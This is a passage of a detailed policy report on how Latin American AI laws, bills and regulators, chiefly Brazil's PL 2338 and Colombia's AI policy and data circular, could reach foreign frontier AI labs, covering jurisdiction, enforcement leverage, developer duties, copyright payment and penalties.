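# Latin American AI regulation and its reach over foreign frontier labs

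## Where can Latin American law take hold of a model built elsewhere?

AI regulation in Latin America consists of the statutes, bills, policy papers and regulators' decisions by which governments in the region try to steer how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Most of the systems at issue come from abroad. A handful of companies, known as frontier labs, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks, including some their makers did not plan for. These labs include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All of them have their headquarters, and most of their engineers and computers, outside Latin America, but people, firms and public offices in the region use their models every day.

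### How a model reaches São Paulo or Bogotá

Training produces a very large file of numbers, the weights, which determine how the model responds to what a user types. The lab normally keeps the weights on servers it owns or rents. When someone in São Paulo asks a question in the ChatGPT app, the phone sends it to those servers and the answer comes back over the network. That person has an account and a contract with OpenAI, although the app came from Apple's or Google's store.

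Firms often use a model through a cloud service instead. An insurer in Bogotá can rent access to a model from Amazon, Google or Microsoft and use it to summarise claims. A local firm can also build a model into its own product. A customer who types a question into a bank's app, for example, may never learn which lab's model wrote the reply.

Brazil's general AI bill, PL 2338 of 2023, distinguishes the parties in such a chain using terms that are useful for the other countries too. A developer builds an AI system, a distributor makes it available to others, and a deployer ("aplicador" in Portuguese) uses it in its own name. A company can have more than one role. For example, a lab that runs its own chatbot is both developer and deployer.

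Some labs, including Meta, have also published the weights of certain models for anyone to download. Once a university in Chile runs a copy on its own computers, the lab can no longer change or withdraw it. Local law can then easily reach the university but can barely reach the lab.

### The layers at which behaviour is set

A rule can only work where somebody makes a decision. A chatbot has at least seven such points, some of which a lab can change in an afternoon, while others take months.

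| Layer | What happens there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The lab chooses the text and images from which the model learns | A collection with little Guaraní in it produces a model that writes poor Guaraní |
| Weights | Training turns the data into numbers that store what the model has learned | A phone number that the model has memorised stays in the weights after the web page disappears |
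| Later training | The lab rewards some kinds of answer and discourages others | The model learns to refuse requests for help with fraud |
| Standing instructions | The lab or a deployer gives the model a text to follow in every conversation | A bank instructs its assistant to answer in Portuguese and to discuss only banking |
| Output filters | A separate program checks replies and stops some of them | A filter blocks a reply that contains someone's tax number |
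| Product features | Designers decide what surrounds the model | The app checks a user's age or labels an image as AI-generated |
| Availability | The company decides where, and to whom, it offers the service | The lab holds back a new feature in one country |

Only the lab can change a model's training data, and a change to the data or to later training usually affects every country where the lab offers that model. Standing instructions, filters, features and availability are easier to vary by country, and a deployer can often set several of them without asking the lab. A company that can meet a national rule by adjusting one of these has little reason to change the model itself. Whether a national rule spreads abroad through the Brussels Effect, in which companies adopt one jurisdiction's rules everywhere because that is simpler, therefore depends largely on whether they can comply through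 local adjustments.

Two Brazilian rules already in force differ in whether an organization using AI can comply on its own. The Federal Council of Medicine, which regulates the country's doctors, has forbidden AI systems to communicate diagnoses, prognoses or treatment decisions directly to patients. That resolution took effect on 26 August 2026, according to the law firm TozziniFreire's survey *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026). A hospital can comply by changing its instructions to the system and the screen the patient sees, without retraining the model. The telecommunications regulator, Anatel, has set eight principles for operators that use AI, including transparency and explainability. An operator cannot on its own make a foreign model explainable. It has to ask its supplier for documentation or find another supplier, so the rule can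 reach the lab only through a customer's request.

### Making a rule and enforcing it

International lawyers distinguish a state's power to make a rule from its power to enforce one. States make rules about conduct abroad fairly freely if it has some link to their territory or people. For example, Brazil's general data protection law of 2018, the LGPD, applies to any company, wherever it is based, that offers goods or services to people in Brazil or handles personal data collected there. A lab in San Francisco with Brazilian users is covered even if it has no office in Brazil.

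Latin American authorities have little power to enforce their laws abroad. Brazilian officials cannot search an office in California or compel an engineer there to open a training set unless the United States cooperates, and courts generally decline to collect another country's regulatory fines. An authority therefore has to use what the company owns, earns or needs in the authority's own country as leverage.

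The scope clause of an AI bill may matter more to a frontier lab than the bill's prohibitions. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* describes Chile's AI bill as covering providers, deployers, importers and distributors, whether national or foreign, that are domiciled in Chile. If the final text follows that description, a lab with many Chilean users but no Chilean domicile could fall outside the law, and the duties would fall on local firms that use its model.

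Brazil's LGPD allows fines of up to 2 per cent of a company's revenue in the country, capped at 50 million reais (about 9 million US dollars) per violation. Chile's bill would allow fines of up to 20,000 UTM, an inflation-adjusted tax unit, or roughly 1.4 million dollars. Both sums are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. An order to stop a practice can cost a company far more, because it could lose the whole local market.

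### What a country can touch

Latin American law can reach a foreign lab most broadly through the lab's users in the region. A consumer authority can collect their complaints, a court can hear their claims, and a lab that wants to keep them has a reason to respond. These users would also lose the most if the dispute ended in a ban.

A court can freeze a foreign lab's local revenue if the money stays in the country long enough. Subscriptions pass through local cards and banks, and business customers pay local invoices. Free accounts bring in little revenue, so a chatbot can have a very large number of users in a country but few assets there.

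A local subsidiary has an address for legal notices, a bank account and staff who must answer to local courts, but it may have no authority over the model. Many such offices handle sales, public policy or customer support, and their lawyers can argue that the parent company abroad makes the technical decisions.

When a court cannot reach a lab directly, it can order Apple and Google to remove the lab's app and network operators to block its address. These companies have reason to comply because they have their own businesses to protect. Such orders control only whether the model is available, and they cut off legitimate users as well as fraudsters. People may also get around them with a virtual private network.

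Data centres in Latin America give regulators limited leverage over foreign models. Google runs one on the edge of Santiago, and the large cloud companies operate clusters in Brazil, Chile and Mexico, but these sites mostly store data and run finished models. An inspector there could learn something about how a service handles Brazilian or Chilean data, but the model was probably trained elsewhere.

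A ministry needs no enforcement power to refuse a purchase, so it can make documentation, testing or local storage a condition of a government contract. Such conditions bind only companies that want the contract.

The same few firms operate at several of these points. Google's parent, Alphabet, owns a frontier lab, an app store, a cloud service and data centres. The Rio Times' *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill* (2026) reported on 4 December that the Chamber of Deputies had approved a bill that could place Meta, Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Microsoft under special antitrust rules. The Senate has yet to decide on the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the five, but they rely on several of them to reach customers, so a competition law could affect the two labs indirectly.

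### How much the region matters to the labs

Brazil has the most leverage over foreign labs in Latin America because so many people there use their products. In August 2025, OpenAI reported about 50 million monthly users in Brazil, who sent some 140 million messages a day, and ranked the country among its three largest markets by weekly users. Brazil's household internet survey of the same year found that roughly a third of internet users, also around 50 million people, had used generative AI. Anthropic reported that Brazil accounted for just under 4 per cent of worldwide use of its Claude chatbot in September 2025. All these figures are more than a year old and probably too low now, and the company and survey totals aren't directly comparable because companies count accounts rather than people.

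Chile, Colombia and Mexico have fewer potential users than Brazil. Chile has about 20 million inhabitants, less than half the number of people who used ChatGPT each month in Brazil in 2025. Colombia has a little over 50 million and Mexico about 130 million. User numbers are a poor guide to income, because a lab may earn more from a modest number of companies in a rich country than from millions of free accounts.

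OpenAI announced its first Latin American office, in São Paulo, in August 2025. Google and Meta have had staff in São Paulo, Mexico City and Bogotá for much longer, mainly because of their advertising businesses, and Google also has an engineering centre in Belo Horizonte. A regulator with a complaint about Google's or Meta's AI can therefore put pressure on a large business outside AI, which it can't do with a lab that sells only a chatbot.

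### Laws, bills and policy papers in December 2026

Brazil, Colombia, Chile and Mexico all have data protection statutes. None of the four has a general AI law.

Brazil's Senate passed PL 2338 on 10 December 2024, and the bill went to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*). The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, set up a special committee of 33 members, plus one rotating seat (Câmara dos Deputados, *Ato da Presidência*, 2025). Motta and the bill's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, later agreed on a final report for 19 May 2026 and a floor vote on 27 May, but neither happened on schedule. In June, Motta made a vote conditional on agreement with the Senate (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*). By July, the Chamber had postponed the vote until after the October elections, though companies still had to meet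 the electoral court's demands for the campaign (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). The bill was still in the Chamber on 5 November, when Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026) described its provision on paying rights holders.

In December 2025 the executive proposed a second bill, which would create a national AI system coordinated by the data protection authority, the ANPD. In June 2026 the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a third, on the rights of AI consumers, as TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) reported.

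Chile's general bill merges two earlier proposals and takes its risk categories from the European Union's AI Act. President José Antonio Kast's government wants a different model. T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reported in August that the science minister, Ximena Lincolao, was preparing a complete replacement that drew on the United States and Singapore. Colleagues, including the finance ministry, then raised technical, legal and budgetary objections to her draft, according to Cooperativa.cl's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026). The Senate's science committee waited for the replacement but did not receive it. In November it unanimously approved the existing bill in general, agreeing to legislate but leaving the details for later, and provisionally set 4 December as the deadline for amendments.

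The start date of Chile's new data protection law is also uncertain. Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026) records that on 20 October a committee backed, in general, a one-year postponement to December 2027. In July, deputies approved another bill, on deepfakes and a "right to digital integrity", in its first general vote, with 128 in favour, according to Cooperativa.cl's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026).

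Peru and El Salvador have gone further and passed AI laws. Peru's Law 31814 of 2023 promotes the use of AI and sets principles for it, and the regulation that followed in September 2025 bans certain uses and imposes duties such as transparency and human oversight on high-risk ones. Those duties depend on what a system does, for example screening job applicants, so they are likely to reach a foreign developer of a general-purpose model mainly through its Peruvian customers. El Salvador's 2025 law created a national AI agency to promote the industry. It offers foreign developers incentives to come to the country and places few demands on a lab that only serves Salvadorans from abroad.

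| Country | Instrument | Kind | Status, with latest dated step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | PL 2338 of 2023, general AI bill | Bill | Passed the Senate 10 December 2024; before the Chamber on 5 November 2026 |
| Brazil | National AI system, with the ANPD as coordinator | Bill | Executive proposed it in December 2025; not law in August 2026 |
| Brazil | AI consumer rights | Bill | Chamber committee approved it in June 2026 |
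| Brazil | Antitrust rules for large technology companies | Bill | Passed the Chamber by 4 December 2026; Senate next |
| Brazil | LGPD, Law 13.709 of 2018 | Statute | In force since 2020 |
| Colombia | CONPES 4144, national AI policy | Policy paper | Government adopted it in February 2025; does not bind private companies |
| Colombia | Data protection, Law 1581 of 2012 | Statute | In force |
| Chile | General AI bill (15.869-19 and 16.821-19) | Bill | Senate committee approved it in general in November 2026; amendments due 4 December |
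| Chile | Deepfakes and digital integrity | Bill | Deputies approved it in general in July 2026 |
| Chile | Data protection, Law 21.719 | Statute | Due to start in December 2026; bill to postpone it by a year before the Senate on 20 October |
| Mexico | Proposals on AI | Bills | No general AI statute |
| Mexico | Federal data protection law for private parties | Statute | In force since March 2025 |
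| Peru | Law 31814 | Statute | In force since 2023 |
| Peru | Regulation of Law 31814 | Binding regulation | Government issued it in September 2025; deadlines vary by sector |
| El Salvador | AI promotion law | Statute | Legislature passed it in February 2025 |

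## What would Brazil's AI bill require of a foreign developer?

PL 2338 would treat a foreign lab mainly as the developer of a general-purpose AI system. Before selling access to its model, the lab would have to assess the model's risks. If it found serious ones, it would also have to document its tests and publish a summary of its training data. It would have to take steps against prohibited uses and pay some of the authors whose works it used in training. The heavier duties, such as impact assessments and human review of decisions, would fall mostly on companies that use the model for sensitive purposes like choosing whom to hire. These duties are not yet binding because the Chamber of Deputies has not voted on the bill.

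Several versions of the bill are circulating. Many English copies reproduce the draft that Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced in 2023, which the Senate later rewrote. The text that went to the Chamber in March 2025 closely follows the substitute that the rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, filed in his *Complementação de Voto* on 3 December 2024. According to the Senado Federal, a committee approved an amended version two days later. The full Senate adopted it on 10 December with one change of wording in article 44, and four senators asked for their votes against the bill to be recorded.

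### Which systems and companies the bill covers

The bill defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from data how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It defines generative AI as a model specifically intended to create or significantly modify text, images, audio, video or code. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is both generative and general-purpose. To count as a developer, a lab must offer the system under its own name or brand, but it need not charge for it, so offering free accounts does not exempt a lab from the bill.

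The strictest duties on labs depend on systemic risk, which the bill defines as the potential adverse effects of general-purpose and generative AI that have a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights. The definition sets no numerical threshold, so a lab would have to judge its model's likely effects on rights, and two labs could reach different conclusions about similar models. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, presumes systemic risk once a developer has used more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model, a figure the lab can check for itself.

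The bill does not apply to systems that individuals use for private, non-economic purposes, systems used only for national defence, or services that only store or transport data. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or goes into service. A lab would have no duties under the bill while it trains and tests a model internally, although Brazil's consumer, data protection, environmental and copyright statutes would still govern that work where they apply. Tests under real conditions, such as a trial with Brazilian customers, would have to follow the bill. Once the lab releases the model, some duties also cover the training stage, because the lab must then describe the data it used.

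The bill is much less clear about foreign companies. Article 1 sets rules for the governance of AI systems "in Brazil". None of the first 70 articles, which contain the main duties and the sanctions, specifies when those rules cover a company abroad or requires such a company to appoint a local representative. The EU's AI Act does both for general-purpose models, and the LGPD has a clause on foreign companies that serve people in Brazil. A Brazilian regulator would probably argue that a lab enters the Brazilian market when it accepts Brazilian users. A lab could concede that point for its chatbot and still deny that Brazilian law governs how it used training data in Texas. Deputies could settle at least the question of serving Brazilian users by copying the LGPD's wording into the bill.

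### Prohibited uses, and whether the ban covers effects

Article 13 prohibits the development, implementation and use of certain systems. Four of the bans apply to systems with a particular purpose:

- inducing people to behave in ways that harm their own or others' health, safety or fundamental rights;
- exploiting people's vulnerabilities to the same end;
- assessing someone's personality or past behaviour to predict crime; and
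- enabling the production or spread of child sexual abuse material.

The article also bans autonomous weapons and "illegitimate or disproportionate" social scoring by public authorities. It bans live facial recognition and similar identification in public places, with exceptions for criminal investigations, missing persons, crimes in progress and the recapture of fugitives.

Few labs build models for these purposes, but almost any general-purpose model could be used for some of them. The most important part of the article for a frontier lab is therefore the paragraph that requires developers to adopt measures to curb prohibited uses of their systems. A lab would probably comply by training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its output and closing the accounts of people who abuse it. The bill doesn't specify how effective these measures must be.

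Lawyers and policy specialists disagree about how far the bill's bans extend. In *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, an analysis for the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil, Zanatta and Rielli (2024) read article 13 as banning the distribution of language models that can imitate characters and encourage harmful behaviour. They gave the example of a 14-year-old in the United States who died after compulsive use of a chatbot that played a character from a television series. CGI.br, the committee that steers Brazil's internet policy, reads the article more narrowly. In a March 2026 technical note, it objected that article 13 bans systems "with the purpose of" causing certain harms, so a system with a legitimate purpose could systematically cause the same harms and still fall outside the ban. Its example was xAI's chatbot Grok, which generated sexualised images of real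 people although nobody had designed it for that.

The text partly supports both sides. The clause on vulnerabilities mentions "the objective or the effect" of inducing harmful behaviour, but the list's opening phrase limits all of it to systems with a harmful purpose. A court that read the opening phrase literally would side with CGI.br.

The duty to curb misuse weakens CGI.br's objection somewhat. A lab that did nothing to prevent prohibited uses would break the law even if its own purpose was innocent, and the regulator could fine it or suspend the system. CGI.br also proposes letting the regulator ban a system by classifying it as an excessive risk, once formal proceedings have proved repeated failure to curb misuse. A lab that responded promptly to known abuse would be unlikely to meet that condition. Without the condition, a ban based on effects alone could cover every general-purpose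 model, since somebody will eventually misuse each of them.

CGI.br also asked deputies to ban systems that produce nude or sexual images of people without their consent. The current clause protects only children and adolescents, although the committee cited research in which women made up more than 90 per cent of the targets of sexual deepfakes.

### High-risk uses and the rights they trigger

Article 14 ties high risk to what a system is used for. The same model would be high-risk when a hospital relied on it for diagnoses and ordinary when a student planned a holiday with it. The twelve listed uses are:

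- safety in critical infrastructure, such as water, electricity and traffic control;
- selecting and assessing students;
- recruiting, evaluating and managing workers;
- deciding who gets essential public or private services;
- setting priorities for emergency calls;
- helping judges establish facts and apply the law;
- autonomous vehicles in public spaces;
- supporting medical diagnoses and procedures;
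- police analysis of large datasets to find patterns of behaviour;
- assessing evidence and predicting offences in official investigations;
- recognising emotions from biometric data; and
- immigration and border control.

Some of these uses count as high-risk only if the system poses a significant risk or has a decisive influence on the outcome. A system that performs a narrow procedural task without influencing the decision is not high-risk. Regulators could add uses to the list after public participation and a study of the likely impact. CGI.br pointed out that the list omits credit scoring, which affects almost every Brazilian adult. It also found that article 14 treats the prediction of offences from personal profiles as high-risk, and therefore lawful, while article 13 forbids much the same practice.

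Everyone who deals with an AI system would have the right to know they are doing so, to have their data protected and to be free from unlawful discrimination. People affected by a high-risk system could also ask for an explanation of a decision, contest it and have a person review it. Companies could withhold trade secrets from an explanation, and they could replace human oversight with other effective measures if they proved that oversight was impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

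Before introducing a high-risk system, a developer or deployer would have to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, according to its role. The assessment would have to cover at least the risks and benefits for fundamental rights, the measures that reduce harm and how well those measures work. The company would have to update it regularly and publish its conclusions, except for trade secrets. If the company learned of an unexpected and serious risk to people's rights, it would have to inform the sector regulator and the other companies in the chain immediately.

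### Duties on general-purpose and generative systems

Accounts of the bill conflict on whether companies must assess a system's risk level before release. Under Article 12, an AI company "may" carry out a preliminary assessment, and a company that does so can expect credit for it if it later faces sanctions. Gomes explained that he had changed the assessment from an obligation to good practice to encourage economic freedom. Under Article 29, however, the developer of a general-purpose and generative system "must" carry one out and look for systemic risk. Brazilian courts usually let a specific rule prevail over a general one. On that reading, a frontier lab would have to assess its model, but a shop that used the model to answer customers' questions would not.

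CGI.br considers the optional rule a mistake, since a company that has not assessed its system cannot know whether the high-risk duties apply to it. It recommends a short compulsory assessment for everyone, with a simpler version for small firms. The ANPD could also correct a company's own classification after hearing from the company, by moving the system into a higher category and ordering an impact assessment.

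If a general-purpose and generative system carries systemic risk, its developer would have to do the following before commercial release:

- describe the model and write instructions that other companies in the chain can understand;
- document the tests it ran to identify and manage reasonably foreseeable risks, and the risks it could not remove;
- use only lawfully collected data, in keeping with the LGPD and the bill's copyright clauses;
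- publish a summary of the training data; and
- apply existing standards for reducing energy use and waste.

These duties would also apply to labs that publish a model's weights under a free licence. Most of the duties require documentation, and a lab that prepares similar documents for the EU would already have much of the material. Only the rule on lawful data and, to a lesser degree, the one on energy directly affect how a lab trains its model. Four amendments would have limited the duties to high-risk systems, but Gomes rejected them because the text already confined the duties to models with systemic risk. The ANPD could also simplify or waive the duties, so how burdensome they are would depend heavily on its later regulations.

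A lab that lets other firms build services on its model would have to cooperate with them for as long as the lab supports the service, so that they can reduce risks and respect people's rights. In the draft of 3 December, Gomes limited this duty to "the extent of its participation".

Article 19 would require synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio or video that an AI system has generated or significantly changed, to carry an identifier that lets people check where it came from, as far as current technology permits. The ANPD would offer free software to help companies comply. It is uncertain whether the rule covers ordinary chatbots and image generators. Its wording applies to any system that produces synthetic content, but the article appears in the section on high-risk systems, and CGI.br concluded that the duty applies only to those.

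### What senators removed in December 2024

Senators weakened the bill in the two weeks before the final vote. Zanatta and Rielli describe a first round of changes on 28 November, when Gomes dropped protections against mass layoffs and a role for workers in preparing impact assessments, as the National Confederation of Industry had requested. On 3 December he removed the AI systems of internet applications from the high-risk list, arguing that the category was too generic. This benefited social networks, because the category would have covered their ranking and recommendation systems.

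The most important cut for frontier labs was the removal of article 31 on 5 December. The article would have required every developer of generative AI, before commercial release, to identify, analyse and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment, information integrity, freedom of expression and access to information. Regulators could have demanded proof of the measures. Marcos Rogério, who led the opposition in the Senate, had proposed deleting the article and said he had feared for freedom of expression. Gomes had kept it in his draft two days earlier. Brasil de Fato quoted Senator Randolfe Rodrigues as saying that the rapporteur had accepted the removal of a "rather confusing" provision for the sake of unity.

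The committee also dropped information integrity from the criteria for adding new high-risk uses. It accepted another of Rogério's amendments, which leaves rules on AI that moderates or recommends online content to separate legislation. That amendment remains in the bill as article 77, and CGI.br has asked deputies to delete it.

As a result, a lab that judged its generative model to be free of systemic risk would have no specific duty to reduce foreseeable harm before release. A lab whose model carried systemic risk would have to document its tests for such harm and the remaining risks, but the article would not require it to reduce those risks to any particular level. The ANPD might be able to restore part of the lost duty by regulation, because article 17 still requires all AI companies to ensure their systems are safe.

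### A foreign model in a Brazilian hiring tool

Suppose a software firm in Curitiba sells a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool sends each CV to an American lab's model, and a supermarket chain uses the ranking to decide whom to interview. Article 14 lists candidate screening as a high-risk use, and the ranking clearly influences the outcome. If the tool only converted CVs into a standard format, it would probably qualify for the exemption for narrow tasks.

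The software firm is the developer of the hiring tool because it markets the tool under its own brand. It also gave a general-purpose model a specific purpose, and under article 18 even a deployer or distributor that changes a system's purpose becomes its developer. The lab remains the developer of the underlying model, and the supermarket chain is the deployer.

| Company | Role | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
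| American lab | Developer of the general-purpose model | Preliminary risk assessment; documentation, lawful data and a training summary if the model carries systemic risk; steps against prohibited uses; cooperation with the software firm |
| Software firm | Developer of the hiring tool | Records of governance measures; operating logs; safety tests; measures against discrimination; impact assessment before sale; information for the chain |
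| Supermarket chain | Deployer | Tests for accuracy and discriminatory results; record of human oversight; its part of the impact assessment; explanation, appeal and human review for candidates |

Suppose a rejected candidate then asks why she ranked low. The chain has to give her a free explanation in plain language within a reasonable time, but its staff can see only the ranking. They ask the software firm, which can describe the instructions it gave the model but not the model's internal calculations. The firm asks the lab, which can supply general documentation and withhold trade secrets. The candidate would probably get a description of the selection criteria and a human review of her application.

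If she sued, she would have an easier case than in an ordinary claim. A judge would have to shift the burden of proof if she was in a weak position to prove her case or if how the system works made proof excessively difficult. She would probably sue the chain and the software firm, since both are in Brazil and made the decisions closest to her case.

The two Brazilian companies could meet most of their duties without changes to the lab's model. The software firm could remove names and addresses from CVs before sending them, rewrite its instructions to the model, and test the rankings for differences between men and women. The bill would affect the lab mainly through requests for documentation from its Brazilian customers.

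### Copyright: disclosure, refusal and payment

Under the copyright clauses, articles 62 to 66, a developer that used protected works to train a model would have to publish a summary of them on an accessible website, within the limits of trade secrecy. Rights holders could forbid the use of their works in developing AI systems. If they objected after training, the company could still owe them damages. Universities, libraries, museums and other research institutions could mine lawfully obtained works for non-commercial research without permission, unless they had ties to a profit-making AI supplier.

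Article 65 would require any AI company that used protected works in data mining, training or development to pay the rights holders. Rights holders could negotiate collectively or individually, or agree to charge nothing. The bill sets no price, but the amount should be reasonable and proportionate, and reflect the company's size and how far its products compete with the original works.

Payment would go only to rights holders who live or are based in Brazil, or in a country that gives Brazilians equivalent protection. American authors generally could not claim it, since the United States has no comparable right to payment. This keeps developers' potential costs well below those of a worldwide right. Foreign record companies and publishers might still claim through their Brazilian subsidiaries.

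Artists argue that AI companies are taking their work without consent and then competing with it. Pro-Música Brasil (2024), which represents record companies, signed a letter in April 2024 asking senators to protect the rights of creators, performers, academics and journalists. Zanatta and Rielli report that singers and actors including Chico Buarque, Caetano Veloso and Fernanda Torres signed a later letter, and that audiovisual workers campaigned for credit, fair payment and the right to object. Data Privacy Brasil (2024) also defended the chapter and criticised both traditional industry and the large technology companies for trying to delete it.

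Rogério proposed an amendment to remove the copyright chapter, arguing that copyright is too complex for a general AI law and needs its own debate. Technology companies also argue that nobody can negotiate separately over billions of web pages, and that developers will train elsewhere if Brazil charges for training. Gomes kept the chapter but accepted several amendments, some only in part, that softened it.

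Article 65's effect on foreign labs depends on whether it covers training abroad. Copyright law normally applies only to copying within the country that enacted it, and the article has no clause extending its reach. A foreign lab could argue that it made all its copies in the United States and owes nothing in Brazil. If that argument succeeded, the payment duty would fall mainly on Brazilian start-ups that train models at home, while the foreign companies that artists had in mind would escape it.

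The bill would require developers of the most capable models, those with systemic risk, to show before commercial release that their data comply with its copyright clauses. A regulator could treat this as a condition for entering the Brazilian market, wherever the training took place. It is doubtful that a lab could prove compliance for data it collected years ago. Smaller foreign models would face no such condition, so deputies would need to add a territorial clause to cover them.

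### Regulators and penalties

The bill creates a national system for AI regulation and governance, known by its Portuguese initials SIA, with the ANPD as coordinator. Sector regulators such as the Central Bank, Anatel and the health regulator Anvisa would supervise AI in their own fields. The ANPD would issue general rules and supervise any economic activity without a regulator of its own. The ANPD would therefore probably be the main authority for a foreign chatbot that the public uses directly, while the Central Bank would supervise a bank's use of the same model.

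The ANPD could audit high-risk systems. The competition authority, CADE, could order developers to give it access to the training, validation and test data of such systems if it had concrete evidence of an antitrust offence. That would give CADE an unusually close view of a model, but only in a narrow set of cases.

Fines could reach 50 million reais per violation or, for private companies, 2 per cent of the group's gross revenue in Brazil in the previous year. The draft of 3 December did not state whether the higher or the lower limit applies, so the maximum for a group with 10 billion reais in Brazilian revenue could be either 50 million or 200 million reais. Neither limit depends on revenue outside Brazil, whereas the EU bases its largest AI fines on worldwide turnover.

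The regulator could also suspend the development, supply or operation of a system, temporarily or permanently, and ban the use of particular databases. Before reaching a final decision, it could impose preventive measures, including daily fines, if it feared damage that would be hard to repair. A company that supplied a prohibited system would face at least a fine and a full or partial suspension of its activities.

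### Why the bill is not yet law

The Chamber's special committee held public hearings in 2025 on subjects including risk categories, copyright and employment. It also had to deal with a legal weakness in the Senate text. Brazil's constitution lets only the president propose laws that give federal agencies new functions, but a senator proposed PL 2338, which gives the ANPD a large new role. A court could strike down that part of the law.

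In December 2025 the government sent Congress PL 6237/2025 to repair the defect. CGI.br's note quotes the bill's clause on the ANPD, which would give the agency full power to make rules, inspect and punish wherever no sector regulator exists. The clause is slightly broader than the one in PL 2338, because it covers "models and applications" in social as well as economic activities, while PL 2338 covers only AI systems in economic activities. Under the government's wording, a lab could find it harder to argue that it supplies only a model and that the law regulates the customer's application instead.

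*Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reported on 9 June that deputies were still drafting their text after the missed votes of May 2026. The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, also wanted an agreement with the Senate, which has the last word on the bill because it started there. If deputies change the text, it returns to the senators, who can accept the changes or restore their own version. Agreeing beforehand would protect deputies from losing their changes, but it also gives both houses a reason to wait. CGI.br had asked the Chamber to leave enough time between publishing the new text and the floor vote for the public to study it.

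Brazil still had no general AI law at the start of December, after the October elections. The congressional year ends on 22 December, which leaves little time for a vote in both houses. The new Congress takes office in February 2027. Under the Chamber's rules, bills from the Senate and the executive carry over, so PL 2338 and PL 6237 would both remain pending. The special committee would not carry over, and the new Chamber would have to choose who takes over the report.

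### Rules in force in the meantime

The ANPD has started to work on AI under its existing data protection powers. In 2025 it opened a pilot regulatory sandbox, in which a few selected companies test AI systems under its supervision. The pilot focuses on making automated decisions easier to understand. PL 2338 would give such sandboxes a stronger legal basis and let regulators suspend some of their own rules for participants, who would remain liable for any damage they caused. The pilot is useful mainly as training for the regulator, and foreign labs are not required to take part.

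Sector regulators have gone further, for example in their rules for doctors and telecommunications operators. The National Council of Justice, which oversees the administration of the courts, adopted a resolution in 2025 on the use of AI by judges and court staff, including conditions for commercial language models. A hospital, a court and a telephone company could therefore use the same foreign model under three different sets of rules, while a shop would have to follow only the general laws on consumers, data and liability.

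## What do Colombia's AI policy documents commit it to?

Colombia has a national AI policy, a regulator's instructions on personal data in AI systems and a Constitutional Court ruling on a judge who used ChatGPT, but no AI statute. Most of these texts assign tasks to Colombian ministries, companies and courts. Only the regulator's instructions have much legal force over a foreign lab, because they interpret a data protection statute already in force, Law 1581 of 2012.

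### What a CONPES document can do

Colombia's president and ministers approve policy papers through CONPES, the National Council for Economic and Social Policy. The National Planning Department drafts the papers with the ministries concerned. An action plan lists who is responsible for each task, the deadline and the estimated cost, and the department tracks progress.

These policy documents coordinate work across the government. They cannot fine companies or impose duties on them, which requires a statute or a rule based on one. They also don't guarantee funding, because ministries pay for their actions out of annual budgets that Congress approves. A later government can amend them, replace them or stop acting on them. They can still affect companies indirectly if they lead a ministry to draft a bill or a purchasing rule.

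### CONPES 4144 and its predecessor

CONPES approved its *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, better known as CONPES 4144, on 14 February 2025, under President Gustavo Petro. The cover names eight bodies: the planning department, the president's office and the ministries of defence, labour, commerce, education, science, and information and communications technology (ICT). It does not name the Superintendence of Industry and Commerce (SIC), which enforces data protection, consumer and competition law.

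The plan has 106 actions and a budget of 479 billion pesos, or about 116 million US dollars, through 2030, according to the consultancy Access Partnership. That averages roughly 1.1 million dollars per action. The actions fall under six strands:

- ethics and governance;
- data and infrastructure;
- research, development and innovation;
- skills and digital talent;
- risk mitigation; and
- use and adoption.

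Colombia's stated objective is to build the capacity to research, develop, adopt and benefit from AI ethically and sustainably. Universidad Externado de Colombia's *Inteligencia Artificial en Colombia* (2025), a one-page summary, describes the conditions behind this objective. Colombia ranked 48th of 62 countries in the 2023 Global AI Index, and 36 per cent of households had no internet access.

CONPES 4144 makes public bodies responsible for addressing AI risk. It does not require labs to test models, report accidents or seek approval before release. To reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, the policy aims to build domestic capacity through data, computing infrastructure and research. Its budget is far too small to pay for a Colombian rival to the frontier models, and its measures to promote AI adoption may well increase dependence, since a ministry that wants to use AI quickly will probably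 buy a service that runs on a foreign model.

The 2025 paper follows CONPES 3975 of 2019, a plan for digital transformation that included AI. That plan ran to 2022 and was estimated to cost about 121 billion pesos, a quarter of the new figure before adjusting for inflation. *National Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a comparison in the Colombian law journal *Ratio Juris*, describes a shift from exploiting big data, the subject of another policy paper in 2018, to a programme that includes ethics, governance and risk. According to Digital Watch's *Colombia’s national AI policy*, the 2025 paper acknowledges that serious gaps in research, infrastructure, talent and access to data remained after the first plan.

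### The SIC's circular on personal data in AI

The Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio (SIC) issued External Circular 002 (*Circular 2 de 2024*, 2024) on 21 August 2024. The circular addresses everyone the agency supervises as data protection authority, which in practice means organisations that decide how to use personal data and those that process it for them, whether they build an AI system or only use one.

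They must weigh any use of personal data in AI against four criteria, which the law firm Cuatrecasas summarised in Cuatrecasas' *La Corte Constitucional y la SIC se pronuncian sobre temas de IA*. Suppose a Colombian shop wants a chatbot to handle complaints and plans to give it each customer's full purchase history:

- *Suitability*: the data must help to achieve the purpose. A purchase history does help to settle a complaint.
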